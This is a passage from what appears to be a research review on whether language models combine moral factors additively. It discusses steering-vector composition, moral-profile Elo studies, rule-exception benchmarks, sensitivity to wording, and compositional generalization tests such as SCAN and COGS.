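The probes don't show how the models combine the words either. A probe that detects "alleged" could get many answers right without using the noun, and Dhar and colleagues didn't change any hidden states to see whether the models' answers depended on them. Researchers who edit a value should measure the hidden states and the answers separately, because an edit can change what a probe detects without changing the model's behaviour, and a poor answer format can hide an edit that worked.

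### Adding two steering vectors

Steering can test additivity more directly. If two concepts have separate vectors that add, adding both to a hidden state should produce both effects at full strength.

Even in simple geometry, this holds only when the vectors are at right angles. If u and v are steering vectors of length 1, adding both raises the score along u by 1 + u·v instead of 1. *ORBIT* (2026), a proposal for steering several traits at once, reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, so each would lose almost half its effect (1 − 0.45 = 0.55). For a casual and an empathetic tone the cosine was 0.46, so each effect would increase by almost half. The vectors also differ in length, and the longer one can dominate the sum. By the same arithmetic, steering towards care alone in the smaller OLMo-2 model should raise the loyalty score by a quarter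 as much as the care score, because the probes for these two foundations have a cosine of 0.25.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every method tested for applying two vectors at once weakened the traits they were meant to produce by at least 15%. One trait often dominated the other, and many of the outputs were somewhat incoherent. Making the vectors equally long improved coherence but seemed to make one trait dominate even more.

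In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish and in 10 to 50 words. They compared steering vectors with written instructions and with "steering tokens", which are vectors trained to stand for an instruction and placed in the prompt. They also trained a token to mean "and", using pairs of 11 behaviours, and kept four other behaviours for testing. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B met both requirements.

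| | Both behaviours familiar to the "and" token | At least one new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Steering tokens without "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% |
| Steering tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% |

Steering vectors failed almost completely, and an automated judge rated the quality of their outputs 1.1 out of 5. Adding the vectors together may not be the cause, though. Radevski and colleagues note that in earlier work, such vectors did much worse than instructions on requirements like these even when applied one at a time. Values may also be easier to steer than exact word counts.

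The trained "and" improved results even for behaviours that were absent from its own training, so it had learned something general about combining them. With three behaviours, at least one of them new, it raised the success rate from 33.2% to 59.5%. Steering tokens and instructions both enter at the start of the network, so every later layer can help combine them, whereas a steering vector changes a hidden state partway through. Asking a model in words to give more weight to both care and fairness may therefore work better than adding two vectors.

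Adding vectors could also fail because, as *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) points out, the best direction for two traits together may lie outside the plane of their separate directions. If so, no adjustment of the two strengths will produce it. The remainder in the dilemma experiment would be an example if it turned out to represent conflict.

### Steering towards loyalty

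An edit to one value should also not change the others. The main steering test by Yu and colleagues didn't track scores for the other foundations. Andersen and Dichas (2026) recorded the scores for all of them in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. The questionnaire has six questions for each of five foundations, and each foundation is scored from 6 to 36. They compared the models with 1,282 Norwegian respondents.

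The steering vector was the hidden state of one sentence about loyalty minus the hidden state of one sentence about betrayal. Adding the vector should push the model towards loyalty, and subtracting it should do the opposite. These are the scores of a small Gemma 4 model, with sanctity labelled "purity".

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
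| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Norwegian respondents | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the authority score by more than the loyalty score, and it lowered care and fairness by almost eight points each. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered loyalty by about as much as steering towards loyalty raised it, but loyalty rose by one point. Both interventions also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores, from 12.6 points without steering to 3.7 with the vector added and 4.7 with it subtracted. Much of the change therefore seems to come from a general disturbance that makes the model distinguish less between the questions.

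Comparing the two steered rows removes any disturbance that is the same in both directions. Loyalty is 4.7 points higher with the vector added than with it subtracted, authority is 5.0 higher and purity is 4.3 higher, while care and fairness are almost 3 points lower. The vector therefore shifts the scores towards all three of the foundations that bind groups. People's scores on these foundations also tend to rise together, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.67. However, Norwegians who score higher on loyalty also tend to score somewhat higher on care (0.37), so the vector doesn't simply reproduce the human pattern.

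Andersen and Dichas used a basic method, with a single pair of sentences and one layer for all models, and they chose the steering strength on a different model. In two Qwen3 models, the same vector removed nearly all differences between the foundations. The models could still separate the two groups of foundations when prompted to. Instructions to answer as someone who values care and fairness, or as someone who values loyalty, authority and purity, shifted the scores by 20 to 33 points in the intended directions, counting both groups together.

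Reblitz-Richardson reports more selective effects in OLMo-2 7B. Removing a moral foundation's direction changed text about that foundation more than text about the others. Adding the direction also had a selective effect, which grew as the direction was added more strongly. But the experiment did not compare these directions with random ones, and the largest effects came at strengths that push hidden states far outside their normal range.

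Strong steering can have unexpected effects even on concepts with clear definitions. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), moderate steering with a mathematical concept's vector moved that concept in the intended direction in 48 of 53 cases in a 32-billion-parameter model. But strongly subtracting a broad concept's vector raised the readings for every concept, by 25 to 143 standard deviations for closely related concepts and by about 1 to 10 on average for the others. An engineer therefore can't assume that subtracting more of a "cruelty" vector will reduce cruelty further, or that it will leave related concepts unchanged.

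### Directions that differ from case to case

An additive factor shifts the hidden state by the same vector in every text. Steering relies on this, because it adds one fixed vector to the hidden state whatever the text. Braun measured how close real shifts come to being the same for each of the 36 behaviours. He took 250 pairs of answers per behaviour, with only one answer in each pair showing the behaviour, and subtracted the hidden states within each pair. He then compared these differences with their average, which is the steering vector.

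For some behaviours the differences pointed in similar directions, and for others they were scattered or almost at right angles to the average. Steering worked better when the directions were similar. Overall, it moved about a third of the test answers in the wrong direction, from 3% for the easiest behaviour to 50% for the hardest. An edit could therefore improve a model's respect for consent on average while making it worse in many cases.

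A model may still represent a concept when the differences are scattered. In some of the datasets that were hard to steer, a different linear probe separated the two kinds of answer, so the information was present but not along the steering vector. Steering vectors for the same behaviour, trained on prompts in different formats, had cosines with each other from 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well on average. Two researchers could therefore find quite different "consent directions" that both steer the model.

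An average can also mix several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made a vector from the difference between medical answers and ordinary ones, then used a small sparse autoencoder to split it into parts. In one layer of a Qwen model, the parts they kept were about cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease. Steering with one part produced more consistent changes across prompts than steering with the whole vector. They also cite earlier work in which steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

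A vector for "respect for consent" could similarly combine components for politeness, legal permission and the absence of force, so steering with it would change all three at once.

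## Whether models judge combinations as their parts predict

Researchers can also test how a model combines moral information without looking at its hidden states. They ask it to judge the parts, use those judgments to predict its judgment of the whole, and compare the prediction with its actual answer.

### People described by two acts

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They first wrote 229 descriptions of a person doing one thing, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich or throwing a cat across the room. Each model saw two of these people at a time and had to choose the morally better one. The researchers used about 1,700 choices per model to calculate an Elo rating for each act. Every act starts at 1,000 points, and the winner of each comparison takes points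 from the loser, with more points for an unexpected win. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 91%, and a lead of 35 points to one of 55%.

Zhang and colleagues then combined acts into "profiles", each describing one person who did two things. A language model had labelled each act as an extreme wrong, a minor wrong, neutral, a minor virtue or an extreme virtue, and its labels matched the median of three human annotators for 90% of the acts. The researchers drew one act at random from each of the four non-neutral levels in each of five moral foundations, for a total of 20 acts. Of the 190 possible pairs, they left out the 30 within a single foundation and used the other 160 as profiles. Each model tested made 1,200 choices between profiles, which gave every profile its own Elo rating. The two rounds included 29,134 choices in total.

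If models add acts up, a profile's rating should follow from the sum of its two acts' ratings. For each model, the researchers fitted the line

profile rating = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + constant

On average, the sums explained 73% of the variation in profile ratings, from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. A model's judgments of single acts therefore predict well how it judges people who did two of them. This is weak evidence that models add their judgments of the two acts, because almost any rule that gives weight to both would produce a strong correlation.

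The slope β averaged 0.862, so profiles whose sums differ by 100 points differ by about 86 points in their own ratings. Part of this compression comes from the rating procedure, since an artificial judge that always chose the profile with the higher sum had a slope of 0.973 instead of 1. Correcting for this raises the models' average slope to 0.889, and all ten slopes remain below 1. The remaining compression may arise because the models sometimes choose less decisively between profiles than the artificial judge did.

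### The premium on extreme virtue

Comparing profiles with equal sums is a better test of addition. Twenty profiles pair an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car and having drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. Ten profiles pair two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving away a sandwich. The sums average 2,119 and 2,120 points, so a model that added the parts would rate both kinds about equally. All ten models rated the extreme virtue with the minor wrong higher, by an average of 35 points (1,098 against 1,063). Zhang and colleagues call this an extremity premium, and it held up in several checks.

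| Check | Premium in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 35.0 | 24.5 to 43.0 |
| Human annotators' labels for the acts | 36.9 | 27.3 to 43.8 |
| Without acts whose labels the annotators disputed | 40.6 | 29.6 to 49.0 |
| Without acts that won or lost every comparison | 42.6 | 30.8 to 51.6 |
| A curve instead of a line between sums and profile ratings | 35.4 | 11.4 to 54.2 |
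| Only profiles with sums within 20 points of each other | 40.1 | 18.6 to 52.8 |

The premium was positive for every model in every check, and an older, smaller Llama model showed a premium of 38 points. But the intervals reflect only the randomness in the models' choices, not the uncertainty from which acts were tested. The main comparison uses five extreme virtues, five minor wrongs and five minor virtues. One of the virtues classed as minor, volunteering to treat highly contagious patients in a deadly epidemic, is arguably not minor. A different set of acts could give a noticeably different premium.

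Twenty-five people also made ten of the comparisons between profiles. In five of these, one profile had a much higher sum, and the participants agreed with the models in 91% of their choices. The other five compared a profile containing an extreme virtue and a minor wrong with one containing two minor virtues. All ten models ranked the same profile higher in each of these five, but the participants agreed with them in only 62% of their choices, and the interval (49 to 76%) includes 50%.

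Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' departure from addition is more uniform than people's judgments. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because each model ranking pools many choices, while the human figure counts individual choices. In all five comparisons, most participants preferred the profile that the models ranked higher.

The parts of the profile ratings that the sums didn't explain were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.57. Some of this similarity may come from the design. Every model judged the same pairs of profiles in the same order, and each profile appeared in only 15 comparisons, so its rating depended partly on the profiles it was compared with.

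### What profiles of two acts can't show

The experiment can't distinguish adding from averaging, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Every profile contains exactly two acts, so the average is always half the sum, and the profiles rank in the same order either way. A judge who adds and a judge who averages would therefore make the same choices and get the same slopes. Only profiles of different lengths could distinguish the two. The distinction matters because people seem to average when they judge character.

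The premium doesn't prove that the acts interact either. Suppose that, relative to a neutral act, an extreme virtue is rated 250, a minor wrong −130 and a minor virtue 60. A profile with the extreme virtue and the minor wrong then sums to 120, and so does a profile with two minor virtues. If the extreme virtue's real value to the model is 290, a model that only adds will prefer the first profile, by 160 to 120. Elo ratings from about 15 comparisons per act could easily understate extremes, because when an act wins nearly every comparison, the results give little information about how far ahead it is. Leaving out the acts that won or lost every comparison reduces this problem, but an act that won 14 out of 15 is also hard to place. The check with a curve doesn't solve it, because the curve changes how sums relate to profile ratings but leaves the ratings of the individual acts as they were.

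The results so far show only that a model's ratings of single acts underpredict how much an extreme virtue counts in a profile. To establish an interaction, the researchers would have to show that replacing a minor virtue with an extreme one improves the model's judgment of a person more when the person's other acts are of some kinds than of others.

Two acts by one person also differ from two factors of one act. Drinking at work doesn't change what happened at the burning car, but Ana's agreement to spar changes the moral significance of her bruise. A model's rating of a single act already reflects how it combined factors such as harm and consent. It could therefore add up its ratings of separate acts almost perfectly and still judge Ben wrong for bruising Ana, despite her agreement to spar.

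### Qualified actions and exceptions to rules

The first tests of factors within one act used short phrases. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on a collection of 1.7 million judgments that ordinary people made about everyday situations. Delphi's answers changed sensibly when a qualification was added. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It also judged that skipping work out of laziness was wrong, but skipping optional work out of laziness was okay. On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

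These examples show that Delphi responded to the qualifications, but not how it combined them with the action. An additive rule would also produce approval of killing the bear to save a child if the rescue's positive weight were larger than the killing's negative weight.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses 148 short cases about three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't "cannonball" (jump in with a big splash) into a summer camp's pool. The cases vary more systematically, by whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule, who benefits, and who suffers. Of the people asked, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting in line, but only 5% would let someone skip a line because their flight leaves in three hours.

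In some cases about the pool rule, the camp wants to protect children's paintings from splashes, and in others it wants to protect an art class from noise. A quiet jump with a big splash defeats the rule's purpose in the cases about paintings but not in those about noise, and a loud jump without a splash does the reverse. As with the patient's two knees, a model can't sort these four combinations correctly by adding a score for the rule's purpose to a score for the kind of jump, so it has to match the jump to the purpose.

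InstructGPT, then one of the strongest language models, had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both kinds of error, of only 54 out of 100. Random answers scored 49. Nearly 99% of InstructGPT's errors came from sticking to the rule when people would allow an exception. Delphi scored 49, no better than chance, despite scoring 92.8% on examples from its own collection. Jin and colleagues also asked InstructGPT about the parts of each case separately. It was clearly better than chance at judging how much harm an act would do, but slightly worse than chance at judging whether the act fitted the purpose of the rule. At least some of its wrong verdicts may therefore come from misjudging individual factors rather than from combining them badly. Prompting it to consider the rule's purpose, the gains and the losses before answering raised its F1 score to 64.

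Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. General-purpose models can respond to context without a special collection of moral judgments, and researchers now measure how far a single change shifts a judgment instead of counting correct answers.

### Changing one factor of an act

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) comes close to providing the grid of cases needed to test additivity. It crosses three factors: whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent could have avoided it, and whether the agent acted or failed to stop someone else. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 scenarios, which gave 400 stories. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park, and residents temporarily lose a place they love. In the unavoidable version, the city would have closed the park for construction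 anyway.

One hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged all eight versions of ten of the scenarios. People found an act less permissible when the harm was avoidable (by 0.24 points) and when it was a means to an end (by 0.09). Both models showed the same pattern. Judgments differed little between acting and failing to act. If anything, people judged acting slightly more permissible, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The stories about failing to act also involve a second person, such as a colleague of Noor's who carries out the renovation, so this comparison changes more than one thing.

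Fränken and colleagues report the average effect of each factor but not the interactions, although their design could reveal them. Their statistical model for the human ratings has one term per factor, so the effects add. An interaction is quite plausible. If the city is going to close the park anyway, it may hardly matter whether Noor uses the closure as a means. The effect of 0.09 could then be an average of a larger effect for avoidable harms and almost none for unavoidable ones.

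Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They altered the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with someone close, so that "hostages" becomes "your family".

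In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models tended to follow the rule, and most companies' newer models followed it more strictly than their older ones. Almost every model became more likely to break the rule after each kind of change, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. So current models can start out strict, as InstructGPT did, and still adjust when given a reason to break the rule.

The size of the shift didn't depend on where a model started. A model that broke the rule in 20% of cases might go to 30%, and one at 40% might go to 50%. This comparison between models doesn't show how one model combines two reasons, even though the pattern looks like addition. Sauter and Schirmer changed only one thing at a time, so, as they acknowledge, they can't detect interactions. Testing two changes together would be fairly easy with their dataset, since 108 of the dilemmas have all three variations.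 Suppose a model breaks the rule 20% of the time in the original, 30% when the hostages are family and 28% when the story describes their screams. If the effects add on the percentage scale, a version with both changes should give 38%. A much higher or lower figure would suggest an interaction, provided the effects also failed to add in log-odds.

In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people responded most to a close relationship (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points). Most models responded more to explicit benefits than to the other two changes. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. A test that compares only final verdicts could therefore overlook a model that gives a factor too much or too little weight.

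Sauter and Schirmer also made steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B from pairs of original and altered dilemmas. On held-out dilemmas, adding these vectors increased the effect of the context, and subtracting them reduced or reversed it. However, when making the vectors, they gave more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. The vector for close relationships may therefore partly encode a general willingness to break rules, so steering with it could affect more than the importance the model gives to family ties.

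### Listing the factors first

A different approach is to make the factors explicit and learn from people how much each one matters. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built a system called COMETH that does this for six kinds of action, such as stealing and euthanasia. They wrote 50 scenarios for each action, and 101 people judged them with "blame", "neutral" or "support". COMETH then works as follows:

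1. For each action, it groups together scenarios that received similar judgments.
2. A language model lists short descriptive features of each group, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and marks which features each scenario has.
3. The system learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a group.
4. It predicts the most common judgment in that group.

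Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when they asked the same three language models directly. The 30% figure appears to include invalid answers as misses, and one of the models often gave none of the three permitted answers. The largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, always gave a valid answer, so its results allow a fairer comparison. The percentages below are averages over the prompts.

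| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54 | 91 |
| Stealing | 34 | 79 |
| Euthanasia | 15 | 67 |
| Illegal protest | 62 | 54 |
| Lying to support someone | 59 | 35 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44 | 31 |
| All six | 45 | 59 |

The real advantage is thus about 14 points, and COMETH did worse than direct questions for half of the actions. The comparison also favours COMETH because COMETH learned from the participants' judgments of other scenarios about the same action, while Qwen received no examples. On euthanasia, Qwen matched the majority less often than random guessing would (33%), so it probably applied a consistently different standard, which a few examples might have corrected. Comparing COMETH with a rule that always gives the most common human judgment for each action would separate what COMETH learned about the action from what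 it learned about the features.

The weights do matter, since accuracy fell to between a third and a half of its usual level when the researchers left out the step that learns them. Feature recognition was less reliable. Given only that a father steals food to feed his starving children, the language model correctly marked "urgent need" and "food for family", but it also marked "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials", none of which were in the scenario.

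COMETH learns separate weights for each action, so it can treat urgency as important for theft and irrelevant for protest. Within an action, each feature contributes to the score separately, with no term for one feature changing another's effect. Some of COMETH's errors may come from interactions it can't express, but they may also come from badly chosen or mislabeled features.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

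All these experiments assume that a model's verdict depends mainly on the moral content of the case. If rewording a question can reverse the verdict, an apparent interaction between moral factors may be due to the wording.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found strong effects of this kind in older models that had to choose whom a self-driving car should spare. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" almost completely reversed the apparent preferences of Llama 2 7B. With the new labels, nearly all its valid answers were "(B)", whatever the option contained. Its moral preferences had appeared only because an earlier study put some characters in one position more often than the other. Llama 3.1 70B did better, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a question only 12.6% of the time.

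That low figure combines choices where the model had a clear preference with choices where it had little or none. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were inconsistent across prompts in about 70% of cases on average when two groups differed only in gender, compared with 16% when the choice was between humans and pets. So the model had a fairly stable preference for saving humans, but its choices between men and women were close to arbitrary.

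van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to say who was at fault.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
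| A short remark that blames or excuses someone | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The position of the instructions | 22.5% |
| An explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Changing an irrelevant detail thus made no more difference than asking the same question again. The point of view and the form of the question mattered much more. The 55% is hard to interpret because another language model had to convert free-form advice into a verdict, and two human annotators who did the same agreed on only 66% of the responses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

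Most of the instability was in close cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time when the story changed, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. A small general shift towards blame would produce this pattern even if the model combined the factors in the same way as before. For example, if a model condemns any act that scores 5 or more, a rewording that adds half a point will reverse its verdict on an act that scores 4.8 but not on one that scores 2.

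Researchers testing additivity should ask for graded scores and use the same wording in all four cases. If a wording adds the same amount c to all four scores in the interaction y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0), its total effect is c − c − c + c = 0, so the estimate doesn't change. Random errors don't cancel in this way. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation s, the error in the interaction has a standard deviation of 2s, compared with about 1.4s for the difference between two scores. It therefore takes twice as many repetitions to measure an interaction as precisely as the effect of a single factor. A wording that affects some of the four cases more than others is a worse problem, because repeating the same wording won't remove the bias. To address this, researchers should repeat all four cases with several wordings.

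Sauter and Schirmer partly did this by averaging 60 answers per dilemma, covering three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. They didn't test whether adding irrelevant details would also shift the answers. The Reddit results for irrelevant details make that explanation less likely, although they come from different stories and mostly different models. Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of the two people, and their models chose whoever came first about half the time, so a preference for one position can't explain the extremity premium. But they asked every model only "which person is morally better", and asking which person deserves more trust, or more blame, might not produce the same premium.

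## Whether learning carries over to combinations never seen

A model that makes the right moral judgment about a boxing match may have been trained on thousands of stories about boxing. To test whether learning carries over to combinations that were not in the training data, researchers have to control that data. Nearly all experiments that do this use artificial commands and simple sentences instead of moral cases.

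### Early failures

The best-known early test is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network has to turn each command into a series of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained small recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on every command about walking, running and looking, but included "jump" only on its own. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

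Accuracy on the same test with "turn left" was much higher, at 90.3%. Commands such as "walk left" also produce a left turn, so the networks had seen that action in many sequences, but they had seen a jump only by itself. In one network, the hidden state for "run" was close to the one for "look" (a cosine of 0.73), while no training command came closer to "jump" than 0.15. The network had learned the word but had not grouped it with the other verbs. Adding different "jump" combinations to the training set raised accuracy on the others only gradually, to 38.3% with eight combinations and 88.4% with 32.

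Kim and Linzen (2020), in a later test called *COGS*, trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. In training, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", while the test used it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The networks translated 96 to 99% of new sentences correctly when the combinations were familiar, but only 16 to 35% when they were not. Scores were at or near zero when the sentence structure itself was new. A model that makes moral judgments also needs to handle familiar people in new roles, since it may have read about Ana only as the person who gets hit and then have to judge a story in which she hits someone.

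These scores are out of date, since the COGS networks had about ten million parameters and no training on other text. Some of their errors also had little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the required notation that strongly affect the scores. A moral test that requires an unusual answer format could have the same problem.

### Practice at combining

A network may need practice at combining things before it can do so reliably. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) on a series of small invented languages. In one, "fep" might mean a blue disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times". The network saw some examples and then had to interpret a new combination. Because the meanings changed from one language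 to the next, memorising them didn't help. After training with this method, which Lake and Baroni call meta-learning for compositionality, the best run got every answer right on a test where people scored 80.7%. The method also brought errors below 1% on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new uses of words.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested one of these trained networks on slightly different problems. They wrote 100 random phrases in the test language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green but 16% when it was yellow. The training languages contained only rules that produce two to eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. When they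 trained a network without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn rules of that length either. They didn't give the new problems to people, though it's hard to believe that people would find yellow harder than green.

Their title refers to an argument that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain why these abilities occur together. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that even perfect test scores wouldn't explain it. For judging Ana and Ben, the errors matter more than the missing explanation. A network trained on many gating factors might learn that one factor can cancel another and still fail on a factor that cancels only half the wrong.

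### How newer models do

Pretrained language models do much better on COGS than the networks of 2020, but their results on SCAN are uneven. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. They scored 81 to 84% on COGS and 69 to 79% on SCAN's "turn left" test, but only 12 to 23% on SCAN commands that need longer action sequences than those in training. Rewarding models for complete correct answers usually worked slightly better than training them to imitate such answers. Models trained by imitation tended to fall back on combinations that were common in training. A model would make the same kind of mistake if it condemned Ben because deliberately causing a bruise was always wrong in its training cases.

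Current models are far more capable than these two, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), specialised methods already reach near-perfect scores on both tests, but they need extra training data or unusual architectures. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, nevertheless describe modern language models as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They trained a model together with a harness, a program that splits a long task into short, familiar pieces and sends them to the model separately. After training on short tasks only, this system coped with tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the model alone improved less. A harness for moral judgments could have the model answer separately whether anyone got hurt and whether that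 person had agreed. Each question would be familiar even if the combination was new, but the harness would still need the right rule for combining the answers.

Combining parts is harder when they interact. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven small transformers to find a series of moves that turns one six-by-six board of digits into another. A later move can cancel or overwrite an earlier one. The largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles but only 55.3% of a set in which moves interact in more complicated ways. When the researchers limited the interactions, the success rate returned to about the ordinary level. The same happened when they supplied every move except the last, so part of the difficulty lay in finding the moves. A moral test should therefore report cases with gating factors separately, because a high average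 over all the new cases could hide failure on them.

### Predicting failures from hidden states

Hidden states may make it possible to predict which combinations a model will get wrong. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do this from the individual concepts alone. For two concepts with one direction each, their measure of interference depends only on the angle between the directions, and it rises as the angle shrinks. They tested it on two-step questions, such as what year the writer of *1984* was born, using only questions where the model could answer each step separately. When they grouped the questions by interference, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell as interference rose (a correlation of −0.855 across groups). Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The result fits the theorem of Uselis and colleagues that reliable recognition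 requires concept directions at right angles.

Garg and colleagues showed that an ideal probe can ignore interference, but Lu and colleagues reply that real networks are noisy. If the cosine between the harm and consent directions is c, a harm probe that ignores consent picks up only √(1 − c²) of the harm signal. At 0.26, the average cosine between moral foundations in the smaller OLMo-2 model, the probe keeps 97% of the signal. At 0.9 it keeps 44%, so the same noise is more than twice as large relative to the signal. The overlap between moral foundations therefore looks too small to cause many failures this way, although the overlap between harm and consent could be larger.

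An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure how consistently a network combines the parts of a phrase. They train a small operator to predict the hidden state of a phrase such as "jump twice" from the hidden states of its parts. The homomorphism error is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual hidden states. This test is broader than a test of additivity because the operator doesn't have to be a sum. Even a gating factor can have a low error if it changes hidden states consistently.

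An and Du trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN and added meaningless words to the training examples. They measured the error between the hidden state an operator predicted for a phrase and the phrase's "actual" hidden state. With more meaningless words, the error rose for modifiers such as "twice", and accuracy on new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, and penalising the error during training improved accuracy. However, they define the "actual" hidden state of a phrase as the average of the hidden states of its words. The operator used for the penalty receives both of these hidden states, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. A moral version of the test should instead predict the hidden state at the end of the whole story.

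### What a fixed representation can carry over

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) derives mathematically how one kind of learner handles new combinations. The learner's representation stays fixed while training adjusts a linear readout. Statisticians call such learners kernel models because the output for a new case depends on the training cases only through their similarity to it. The paper assumes that the similarity between two cases depends only on how many components they share. A deliberate bruise with consent is then as similar to a deliberate bruise without consent as it is to an accidental bruise with consent.

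It helps to imagine that the representation has a unit for each component and one for each combination of components, such as "harm", "consent" and "harm with consent". All the readout weights start at zero, and training changes a unit's weight only if the unit is active in some training case. For a familiar pair of components, the output is:

f₁(harm) + f₂(consent) + f₁₂(harm, consent)

The last term lets the learner memorise any verdict. If the pair never occurred in training, this term is still zero, and the output is f₁ + f₂. With three or more components, the learner also adds a term for every smaller combination that did occur in training. This result, the kernel theorem, means the learner can fit any training set but can treat new cases only as sums of parts it saw in training.

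Whether the effect of consent can carry over to new combinations depends on which cases the learner has seen. Suppose harm without valid consent scores −6 and everything else scores 0. The cases also vary in setting, and in some a spiked drink makes consent invalid.

| New case | Closest cases in training | Can the readout get it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Consented harm in surgery | Harm without consent and consent without harm, in every setting | No, the sum is −6 |
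| Consented harm in surgery | Consented harm in sparring and tattooing | Yes, the term for "harm with consent" can be +6 |
| Harm in surgery, with consent given after a spiked drink | Every pair of these factors, but never all three | No, the pairs give 0 |
| Harm in surgery, with consent given after a spiked drink | All three factors together in sparring | Yes, the term for all three can be −6 |

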